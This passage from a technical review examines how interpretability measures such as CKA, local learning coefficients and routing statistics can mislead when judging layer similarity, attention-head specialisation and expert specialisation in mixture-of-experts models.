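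They also trained a network to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores they chose while keeping its predictions the same. The original network was 85.9 per cent accurate. A version with the similarity between all layers pushed up reached 85.5 per cent, and a version with it pushed down reached 85.4 per cent. They also produced score maps in the shape of a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracy never below 85.3 per cent. In the network whose layers had become more alike, they found that training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, although nobody had specified that solution.

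Davari and colleagues point out that such distortions may never arise in many applications. The result matters more if developers use CKA as a training target, because training could satisfy a penalty for similar layers by shifting the representations of a few inputs, without changing the network's behaviour.

High CKA scores can be just as misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained on correct labels with one that had memorised random labels and one that was untrained. The early layers of all three had fairly high CKA scores, although their filters looked drastically different and were not equally useful for classification. Conversely, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that strong, irrelevant noise can suppress CKA between otherwise identical representations.

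### Scores from too few inputs

The ordinary version of CKA gives high scores to unrelated data when there are many neurons and few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for random data. For two layers with P neurons each and N inputs, it simplifies to

expected CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

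Two unrelated layers with 1,024 neurons each, compared on 1,024 inputs, should score about 0.50. The score rises to 0.91 with ten times as many neurons, and falls to 0.09 with ten times as many inputs instead. This happens because every input is highly similar to itself in both layers' similarity tables. When there are many neurons and few inputs, these self-comparisons outweigh the comparisons between different inputs.

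A corrected estimator leaves those entries out and adjusts for their absence, which brings the expected score for unrelated data to about zero. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on image classifiers and recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same pictures. With magnetic recordings, uncorrected CKA was just as high after the researchers shuffled them so that they no longer matched the pictures. The corrected score was zero with or without shuffling, so the apparent resemblance had nothing to do with what people were looking at.

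This bias can also distort comparisons between checkpoints, even though the number of neurons stays the same. Neurons in a real layer are correlated, so the bias depends roughly on how many directions the layer uses. A fall in effective rank can therefore change an uncorrected CKA score. Nguyen and colleagues used the corrected estimator, so this bias did not cause the blocks they found.

Estimates from small samples remain imprecise even after the correction. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images, while a version that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000.

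### Tests with known answers

CKA is one of many similarity measures. Some rotate one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible and measure the remaining mismatch. Others compare each input's nearest neighbours, or the topology of the representations. Choosing between them is difficult because nobody knows how similar two real networks truly are.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of similarity measures built from cases where the right answer is at least partly known. It has six tests, covering 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets. In the first test, some models learn from correct labels and others from labels that are partly or wholly random. A good measure should score pairs of models from the same group higher than pairs from different groups. The second test adds a shortcut to the training data, which is a feature that reveals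 the label for some share of the examples. The third varies how much the training inputs were altered, and the fourth checks whether neighbouring layers score higher than distant ones. The last two check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions.

No measure was best for every kind of data. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs (data about networks of linked items). On the text encoder BERT, the similarity it found between layers had a correlation of 0.96 with how close together they were. But it scored only 0.38 out of 1 at separating BERT models that had learned to rely on the shortcut to different degrees, while measures based on nearest neighbours scored 0.64. CKA scored 1.00 on the same test with an image classifier.

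This gap is a problem for a safety monitor, because whether a model relies on a shortcut is much closer to what people want to know than whether layer 7 resembles layer 8. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues also describes experiments on BERT and image classifiers in which a measure based on rotation generally tracked changes in behaviour more closely than CKA did.

### Do all large models converge?

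Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different starting weights had more similar representations when the networks were wider. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjecture more broadly that models trained on images, text or other kinds of data are converging on similar representations of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

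The best-known evidence comes from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image-caption pair, Huh and colleagues listed the ten pairs with the nearest images according to an image model, and the ten with the nearest captions according to a language model. The score is the average share of pairs that appear on both lists. It was higher for more capable language models. Huh and colleagues relied on this neighbour score because CKA had shown only a weak trend.

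The agreement was far from complete. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with one image model and one language model and got 0.135, which is between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Wider models score higher because the measures are biased towards models with many neurons. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best score tends to be higher by chance.

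Gröger and colleagues correct the similarity scores by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They count as similarity only the part of the real score above a level that shuffled data rarely reach. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between those inputs or in the overall arrangement.

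Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbour score shows detailed agreement. In a collection of only 1,024 items, the nearest item may not be very similar. In a large enough collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car might be cars in the same pose for an image model, but captions about the same make for a language model. When the researchers expanded the collection to 15 million items, the score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. The score between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew. The score between image and language models also held steady if the lists of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. This suggests that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

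Researchers still disagree about the trend. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it continued, even with a calibrated score, as long as the captions were informative enough. It also found that image and language models remained far less alike than two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found that language models differ in how consistently they represent several captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changed which models appeared to agree most with image models. The evidence supports shared coarse structure but doesn't prove that models converge on a single representation.

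### Why a shared picture of the world is not a shared objective

EPFL's article *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* notes that the Platonic hypothesis had raised hopes that advanced AI systems might become easier to align. Gröger, who works at EPFL, responds that models can still differ significantly in how they represent the world as a whole. But even if their representations converged completely, we would learn little from that about the models' goals.

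The models in these comparisons had different training objectives. The language models learned to predict text, while the image models learned from pictures in several different ways. Any agreement between them arose despite those differences, and most likely comes from the world that the pictures and captions both describe. *Reality and Practice*, which accepts the findings but rejects the Platonic reading of them, makes the related point that the measures compare only relations between inputs, and that in the mathematical analysis by Huh and colleagues the representations converge on a statistic of which things occur together in the data.

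A system's objective also depends on how it uses its representations. For example, two chess programs could have identical layers that estimate the chance of winning after each possible move, but one could play the move with the highest estimate and the other the move with the lowest. Every pair of corresponding layers would have a CKA of 1, even though the programs have opposite objectives.

The near-identical layers that Nguyen and colleagues studied within one model shared a strong signal about background colour, so such similarity isn't evidence of a single aim either.

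### What a monitor based on CKA would need

CKA could still help detect redundant layers during training. A monitor would have to use the same inputs at every checkpoint, preferably 10,000 or more, because different inputs can change the result. Nguyen and colleagues saw markedly different patterns when they tested classifiers of everyday objects on images of tissue samples. The monitor should also repeat each comparison without the most dominant inputs. If a block of similar layers disappears when the most dominant 1 per cent are left out, the similarity comes from those inputs and doesn't hold for the layers in general.

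The estimator needs the bias correction, and shuffled inputs should give a score near zero. Comparing each checkpoint with earlier ones is also useful, because the pattern of similarity between layers can stay the same while the representations change.

Even a corrected score needs a baseline from training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, a rise in similarity might be ordinary variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues trained ten networks of each design and found that the size and position of the block varied from run to run. Ten runs are practical for a small image classifier but not for a leading language model. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that their findings come from large networks trained on relatively small datasets.

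Finally, if similarity rises, researchers should test what the layers do. One option is to train a simple classifier on each layer's representations, as Kornblith and colleagues did, and see at which layer its accuracy stops improving. Another is to run the model without a layer that seems redundant. If performance drops sharply, the layer was contributing something that the similarity score didn't measure.

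## How attention heads take on different roles during training

During training, many attention heads take on recognisably different roles. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked this change in a small language model. Unlike CKA, their measure is computed for one head at a time, and it estimates how tightly the data constrain that head's weights. The heads had similar values on this measure at first, but the values diverged during training.

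Most of the team worked at Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. They trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each for about 50,000 steps on the Pile, a large public text collection. The model had no MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately in most transformers. The label 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, counting both from zero.

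### How far the weights can move

The measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. A model is singular when different settings of its weights give the same predictions, so the weights cannot be determined uniquely from the data. For example, if a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged.

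In plain terms, the LLC describes how much the loss rises when someone nudges the weights around their trained values. For trained weights w*, the estimate is

λ̂(w*) = nβ [E ℓₙ(w) − ℓₙ(w*)],

where ℓₙ is the average loss on n examples and E is the average over many nudged settings w. A sampling program draws each setting with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβ ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps them close to w*. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 200. If the nudged weights have a loss 0.4 higher than w* on average, the estimate is 30 × 0.4 = 12.

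Because the sampler avoids high losses, it moves less in directions where the loss is steep. Suppose the loss rises as aw² for a single weight w, and ignore the second term. The average rise is then 1/(2nβ) for any value of a, so the estimated LLC is 1/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds 0, and one whose loss rises only as w⁴ adds 1/4. The LLC is roughly half the number of directions in which moving the weights raises the loss. Wang and colleagues interpret it as a measure of complexity, the amount of information needed to specify weights that work well.

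The LLC has two refined versions. The weight-refined version nudges only one head's weights. The data-refined version measures the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. Combining them gives an estimate of how tightly code constrains a particular head.

### Sixteen heads drawing apart

To find out what each head did, the researchers replaced its output with the average of that output and looked at which predictions worsened most. Two heads in layer 0 attended to the previous token, and one attended to the current token. Two heads in layer 1 were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains an unusual name and later repeats the first half of that name, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and predicts the second half. The remaining eleven were multigram heads, which mostly memorise common phrases such as "keep … safe", though some also match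 brackets.

The LLC curves of different heads were similar early in training and then separated. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the types of head. In layer 1, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, ended with lower LLCs than heads that had memorised many phrases. This is consistent with interpreting the LLC as a measure of complexity, since a copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

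The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, finished training with almost the same local learning coefficient (LLC) on general text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC on code from GitHub. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code, and tested this by removing each head in turn. Removing 1:6 most harmed the model's predictions on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. The two heads had also formed several thousand steps apart. Two heads with equal LLCs can therefore do different work, because the LLC measures how much the data constrain a head, not what the head computes.

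Some roles moved from one head to another. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases like "years ago", but head 1:0 had taken over by the end of training. Head 0:7 first completed words such as "transactions" and later helped head 1:5 close nested brackets. A count of distinct roles could stay the same between two checkpoints even if the heads had exchanged them.

The clustering is weaker evidence than the match with head types suggests. There were only eight curves per layer, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye after the standard quality scores proved unhelpful. However, clusters fitted to the first training run mostly carried over to three further runs with different random seeds. Two of the four runs developed only one induction head and one previous-token head, so the number of heads in each role depended partly on chance.

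Wang and colleagues also note two limits of the LLC estimates. The theory assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. The true LLC of a transformer is also unknown, so they trust the ranking of the heads' values but not the values themselves. This is a problem for the main finding, because a ranking can't show whether the gaps between heads are widening. The case for differentiation therefore depends heavily on the separate evidence about what the heads do.

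### Nudging a head or removing it

Researchers usually test a head's importance with ablation, replacing the head's output and measuring how much the loss rises. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output, or its output on an unrelated input. Estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) involves changing weights rather than activations.

Wang and colleagues tracked all three kinds of ablation through training and found that the results broadly agreed with the LLC. When they replaced a head's outputs with outputs from unrelated inputs, the final ranking of the heads was very close to their ranking by LLC. The current-token head and induction head 1:6 stood out more clearly by LLC than by ablation. Ablation showed more clearly that head 0:0 behaved unlike the other multigram heads for much of training, when it seems to have attended mainly to spaces.

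Ablation takes less computation, but the result depends on what replaces the head's output. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that ablation can also understate a head's importance. Later layers sometimes compensate for the missing head, which researchers call self-repair.

### Susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues, also at Timaeus, extended the LLC into a measure of how each head responds to each token. The procedure nudges a head's weights many times and records two numbers for each nudge: the rise in the overall loss, R, and the loss on one particular token minus the overall loss, T. The head's susceptibility to that token is

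χ = −Cov(R, T).

If the value is negative, nudges that impair the head also make the token less likely, so the head supports that prediction. If it is positive, they make the token more likely, so the head was suppressing it. The susceptibility also approximates how fast the head's LLC would change if the token became more common in that context.

In the same 3-million-parameter model, each token has a profile of sixteen numbers, one per head. In each layer, a single direction along which all eight heads responded alike accounted for most of the variance in these profiles (95.3 per cent in layer 0 and 99.1 per cent in layer 1). The effective number of independent response patterns among the eight heads was therefore at most about 1.3 in layer 0 and 1.1 in layer 1.

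But in all four training runs, the next direction separated the heads involved in induction from the others, even though it accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the variance in layer 0 and 0.4 per cent in layer 1. An effective number would have made the heads look almost interchangeable, because the differences in their roles accounted for so little of the variance.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated the profiles at several checkpoints. The direction common to all sixteen heads accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end of training, so the remainder grew about fourfold, from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent. Part of this growth occurred as the induction heads formed. The four runs used different heads for induction, but their profiles developed a very similar overall organisation.

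### What happens in larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They calculated profiles for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters of tokens to which the heads responded in similar ways. An opening parenthesis fell into one cluster when it began the arguments of a function and into another when it began a multiple-choice option. Different letters fell into the same cluster when each was a variable after a multiplication sign.

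These clusters held together in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but a new search of the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that the method works on the largest models. Their results come from fully trained models and describe groups of tokens, so they do not show when heads took on distinct roles or how many did.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), a separate group at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied a larger model, Pythia-1B, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Pythia-1B is one of the models whose effective rank falls, rises and falls again during pretraining. The group measured 128 heads and 16 MLPs at 154 training checkpoints on a task that requires the model to close nested brackets.

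They found that, at this scale, the sampler usually used to estimate the LLC moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling the region around the trained model. They made much smaller changes to the weights instead and checked that the predictions stayed almost the same.

For each component, they calculated the steepness of the loss summed over all directions, and an estimate that comes closer to counting the constrained directions. Changes in steepness tracked changes in the effect of removing the component (its ablation curve), with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared. Replacing a component's own ablation curve with the median curve for all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. Between pairs of components, the median correlation was 0.91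 for steepness curves and 0.47 for ablation curves.

The count was more specific to each component, with a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with the median. But it barely tracked the growing importance of the 26 components that Ji and colleagues had identified as the bracket-matching circuit. Comparing components in a large model therefore requires removing the common trend first, and may still miss the components that matter most. The evidence is also narrow. At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate and ablation ranked the components similarly on artificial bracket strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

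### Why heads separate

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, built a model of attention simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a sequence of noise tokens, one of which also carries a signal, and the task is to retrieve that token. Each head is a single vector of D numbers and attends most to the tokens that point in the same direction. The output is the average over heads.

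In one version, the signal has a constant part and a variable part whose sign flips at random between sequences. All the heads first learn the constant part. They later split, some aligning with the positive sign of the variable part and some with the negative. The length of the first phase does not depend on D, but the time before the second phase starts grows with the logarithm of D. When there are several variable parts of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first.

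The analysis tracks the overlap between heads, which is the dot product of their lists. Treating the lists as vectors and dividing the overlap by both their lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if two heads have learned only the constant part, each is (1, 0) and their cosine similarity is 1. If they later become (1, 1) and (1, −1), it falls to 0.

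But the cosine similarity is also close to 0 before training, because long lists of random numbers are nearly always almost at right angles. By this measure, untrained heads are already about as different as they can be, even though none does anything useful. The similarity rises as the heads learn the constant part and falls when they specialise. The LLC curves, however, start close together. The two measures differ at the start because cosine similarity compares the weights themselves, while the LLC compares how tightly the data constrain them.

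Cosine similarity has another drawback in real transformers. Each head has several weight matrices, and a change to one can cancel an invertible change to another, so two heads can compute exactly the same function with quite different weights.

Heads can also differ after training without having learned anything useful. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analysed a similar model trained on a limited set of examples. With few examples and only a weak penalty on large weights, the heads became different by fitting chance features of those examples. They aligned with separate parts of the real signal only when there was enough data. The paper also reports a related pattern in small BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words. As the number of training sequences increased, heads that tracked grammatical relations emerged over a fairly narrow range.

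### Different heads can still be redundant

Sagitova and colleagues cite two 2019 papers as evidence that many attention heads are unnecessary. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by Michel, Levy and Neubig and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* by Voita, Talbot and colleagues both found that a substantial fraction of the heads in a trained model could be removed with little effect on performance. In their subtitle, Voita and colleagues write that specialised heads do "the heavy lifting".

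One way to reconcile these results with differentiation is that heads with different specialities can back each other up on the same task. If either of two heads can supply a piece of information, removing one does almost no harm, but removing both may do a lot. Ji and colleagues found this in the first layer of Pythia-1B, where removing all eight heads together did far more harm than the sum of the eight separate removals. Their measurements of steepness did not detect this backup either. The changes in steepness, summed over the eight heads, had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the separate effects but only 0.03 with the effect of removing the whole group.

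A head may also have a distinct role that rarely matters. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand and has no effect on the rest. Removing it raises the average loss by only 0.002, although the model gets much worse at predicting those tokens. A small change in an overall score is therefore weak evidence that two heads do the same thing. Some heads may also differ only because of noise, as in the model that Catteau and colleagues analysed. Removing such heads loses nothing useful.

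In the model of Sagitova and colleagues, surplus heads can harm performance. Standard attention forces every head to contribute to the output, so a head that has found no signal adds noise. The researchers tried a different rule that lets the model turn down such heads for each input. When the signal could take only a fixed number of forms, adding heads and variety among them under this rule stopped improving performance once there were as many heads as forms.

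### Different roles under one loss

Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a small model whose sixteen attention heads were all trained on the same loss, the error in predicting the next token. The heads still took on different jobs and worked together. For example, head 0:7 and other heads in layer 0 passed on information that head 1:5 needed to close nested brackets.

The analysis by Sagitova and colleagues shows how a single loss can make attention heads diverge. Once the heads have learned the constant part of the signal, moving them all the same way along the flipping part lowers the loss on half the sequences and raises it on the other half. The loss falls fastest when some heads move one way and some the other, which lets the group cover both cases. Growing differences between the parts are not evidence that the system has several objectives, as with Balch's soccer robots.

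## Whether experts in a mixture-of-experts model do different work

Designers of mixture-of-experts models plan for a division of labour, whereas attention heads take on different roles without being assigned any. In these models, a router sends each token to only a few of a layer's experts. Researchers disagree about whether the experts come to specialise, for example in law or chemistry, partly because some measure which tokens each expert receives and others measure what the experts do with them.

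### How tokens reach the experts

The router holds one list of numbers for each expert. It scores an expert by taking the dot product of that list with the token's representation x. It then turns the scores into positive weights g₁, g₂ and so on, which sum to 1, and keeps the k largest. The output of the layer is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum covers only the selected experts. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight of them for each token.

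An expert that receives more tokens early in training can improve faster, so the router sends it still more, and the others hardly learn. This is called expert collapse. Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, trained language models with 32 experts per layer and found that the number in use shrank when nothing counteracted this process. Chi, Dong and colleagues gave an early warning in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2022). Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, cite that paper for the danger that a poorly trained router leaves some experts inactive and others redundant.

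Most developers therefore add a load-balancing loss. For E experts it is

L = αE Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight it gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the loss. With four experts and one expert per token, EΣfᵢPᵢ is 1 if each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and 4 if a single expert gets them all. In the models that Omi and colleagues trained, this loss kept all the experts in use.

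Balancing the load across experts does not make them different. *GatePro* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the router can give every expert its share of tokens and still keep selecting similar experts together. Omi and colleagues argue that the load-balancing loss even encourages duplication. When the router has to keep its choices nearly even, a small change in a token's representation can send the token to a different expert, so several experts end up learning from the same kind of token.

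### Measuring traffic and measuring work

One measure of how the router distributes inputs among experts is the effective expert count, which is the effective number calculated from the experts' shares. It depends on whether one pools the shares across inputs first. If half of all inputs go entirely to expert A and the other half entirely to expert B, the count is 1 when calculated for each input and then averaged, but 2 when calculated from the pooled shares. A low pooled count indicates collapse, while a low count per input may only mean that the router makes clear choices.

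The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the experts' shares are. It is the average gap between two experts' shares, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 when all shares are equal, and 1 − k/E when k of E experts have equal shares and the rest have none. For example, it is 0.875 when 8 of 64 experts split the work equally.

Jaccard overlap compares the sets of experts that a model uses for two kinds of text. It is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of eight experts with seven in common have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78.

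Other measures compare the experts themselves. One is the cosine similarity between two experts' outputs on the same input. Another is the cosine similarity between their weights, with each expert's weights written as one long list.

Every routing measure can indicate a perfect division of labour even when the experts do the same work. Suppose a layer has two experts that compute exactly the same function, and the router sends all legal text to one and all chemistry text to the other. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the pooled effective count is 2, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the Jaccard overlap between law and chemistry is 0. But the experts' outputs have a cosine similarity of 1 on every input, and deleting either expert and sending its tokens to the other would not change any prediction.

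Comparing the weights might not reveal the duplicate either, because reordering one expert's hidden neurons can bring the similarity of the two lists of weights close to zero without changing what the expert computes.

The routing measures can also understate how much experts differ. If the router sends law and chemistry text to the same two experts, the Jaccard overlap between the two subjects is 1, but one expert might complete long words while the other closes brackets.

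### The Standing Committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that specialisation by subject is largely an illusion. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each question they recorded the router's weights in every layer at the last token, then averaged these weights within each domain and compared the top experts across domains.

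The mean Jaccard overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, two domains typically shared seven or all eight of their top eight experts, whereas two random sets of eight out of 64 would share one on average. The lowest overlap was 0.53, in Qwen3.

The researchers call the most consistent of these experts the Standing Committee. An expert qualified if it was among the top k in more than 80 per cent of the domains and had a good combination of high average rank and stable rank. Committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5 per cent of a layer's routing weight. A case study of individual tokens linked committee members to words such as "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to many different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that a small core handles grammar and the framing of the problem, while the other experts supply specialist knowledge.

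To test whether the core matters, the researchers blocked the committee of one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the three layers they highlight, blocking it cut the share of correct answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, and the model often gave no answer at all. This shows that the model relies on these experts, but not that they matter more than other, equally busy experts, which the researchers acknowledge they did not block for comparison.

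They also report Gini coefficients of 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3, and suggest that larger pools of experts strengthen the dominance of a few. But if each model used the same k of its E experts equally and never used the rest, its Gini coefficient would be 1 − k/E, which gives 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94. The high coefficients therefore add little to the finding that the domains share their top experts, and the increase from OLMoE to Qwen3 comes almost entirely from Qwen3 having more experts that go unused.

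### The last token of a multiple-choice question

The choice of token probably inflates the overlap. At the end of a multiple-choice question, the model has to produce the letter of an answer, whether the subject is law or chemistry. If the prompts also end in the same characters, the router receives the same token for every subject. That token's representation still carries information about the question, so the router could have chosen different experts. But a position where the task and wording barely vary is a poor place to test for specialisation by subject.

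Another reason for doubt is that OLMoE was trained with a load-balancing loss, which pushes the router to use all 64 experts about equally. Unless that loss failed, the same few experts could hardly take such a large share of the routing weight at every position. They more likely dominate at this position, while other experts dominate elsewhere.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that format matters. They identified the neurons that contributed most to each kind of text within the experts of six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two samples of multiple-choice questions from the same category shared 67 per cent of these neurons, and two samples of ordinary text to be continued shared 61 per cent. Samples in different formats shared only 35 per cent, even though their content came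 from the same category. These figures describe neurons, so they do not show how much of the 0.87 comes from format.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that multiple-choice questions had caused their result by repeating the analysis on 1,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text. They used only DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Because C4 has no subject labels, they grouped the passages by language into European languages, Asian languages, Arabic, and English with Russian. They again found small committees. In the 14 layers they list, committees of one to four members carried between 12 and 66 per cent of the routing weight. They conclude that the committees do not depend on the multiple-choice format.

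However, the paper does not report a Jaccard overlap for C4, which is web text. In eight of the 14 layers, the C4 and MMLU committees share exactly one expert, and in the other six they share none. In layer 11, for example, the committee consists of experts 28, 43 and 54 on MMLU and of expert 16 alone on C4. Routing was concentrated on a few experts for both kinds of text, but they were mostly different experts, which is hard to reconcile with a core that serves every domain.

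Routing also seems to depend on language more in some models than in others. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares the average routing weights that experts receive on Hebrew and English. In a Qwen base model, 56 per cent of the experts received clearly more weight on one language than on the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

### Experts with several unrelated jobs

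The same experts could be the top ones for both law and chemistry and still do different things in each. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes that each expert serves many narrow, unrelated kinds of input, which it calls superposed specialisation. For example, it describes an expert that responds both to preprocessor commands in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

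They give two reasons why training might produce such combinations. Code and cooking rarely occur in the same context, so one expert can handle both with little interference. The load-balancing loss may also split a single subject among several experts, because a small batch of training text covers only a few subjects but the loss still pushes the router to spread the batch's tokens over all the experts.

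To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable thing. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They had a language model write a short description of each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE. Twenty features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6 groups.

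Lasy and colleagues contrast these results with the single group they would expect if each expert had one coherent domain. That standard is very strict, because with 50 groups for all of language, a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several. The comparison with 16.6 is more informative and suggests that an expert's features are somewhat related but far from limited to a single subject.

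In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, though they agree that experts do not specialize in subjects. To measure routing, they record which tokens an expert receives. To measure function, they identify which words its output makes more likely. For both, they sort the vocabulary into groups and calculate how far the expert's distribution over the groups departs from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

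In OLMoE's late layers, functional specialisation rose sharply, and it was much higher when measured with 5,000 narrow groups than with ten broad ones. Herbst and colleagues take the difference between groupings as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But merging narrow groups into broader ones can never increase this kind of measure, so narrow groups will tend to score higher whatever the experts do. The rise in the late layers is better evidence of specialisation, since it also appears when the number of groups stays the same. It shows that experts have more distinctive effects on the output towards the end of the network.

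The disagreement about whether an expert does one job or many comes partly from how the researchers chose their examples. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label each expert from the 20 passages in which it contributed most strongly, which would favour its most prominent job. Another model then used the label to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it was not. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Lasy and colleagues note that answering "active" every time would score 0.67. When they tested the same labelling method with 15 active passages, 85 inactive ones and stricter instructions, it scored 0.31 on OLMoE. Their own descriptions, which list an expert's separate features, scored 0.60.

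In image models too, the pictures routed to an expert can be misleading about what it does. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, trained small models whose routers seemed to sort pictures by category, mainly into living and non-living things. They then sent every picture through every expert, regardless of routing, and recorded which pictures each expert responded to most strongly. One expert that had seemed to specialize in deer responded most strongly to grainy textures, which the pictures of deer happened to have.

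Zhou and colleagues' neuron counts help to reconcile the accounts. They ranked neurons by their contribution to the layer's output, including the weight that the router gave their expert, and compared the top 6.25 per cent between text samples. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. The neurons for one domain were spread unevenly over many experts that also served other domains. Between 13 and 23 per cent of the experts held most of the neurons that were important to only one domain, and the router favoured those experts when it processed that domain. An expert can therefore be partly specialised in a subject, and comparing whole experts will miss much of the difference between subjects.

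### Different weights and similar outputs

Some developers try to make experts different by pushing their weights apart. Kim (2026), in *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, tested this in a language model with about 130 million parameters and eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Kim measured overlap as the squared cosine similarity averaged over pairs of experts, so two vectors that point in exactly opposite directions count as fully overlapping.

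Without any intervention, the experts' weights had an overlap of about 0.0005 and their outputs an overlap of 0.57, which correspond to typical cosine similarities of about 0.02 and 0.76. The two experts that the router selected for a token tended to produce similar outputs even though the experts' weights were nearly orthogonal.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one expert multiplies its input by the matrix W₁ and the other by W₂, where

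W₁ = [1 0; 0 1] and W₂ = [1 0; 0 −1].

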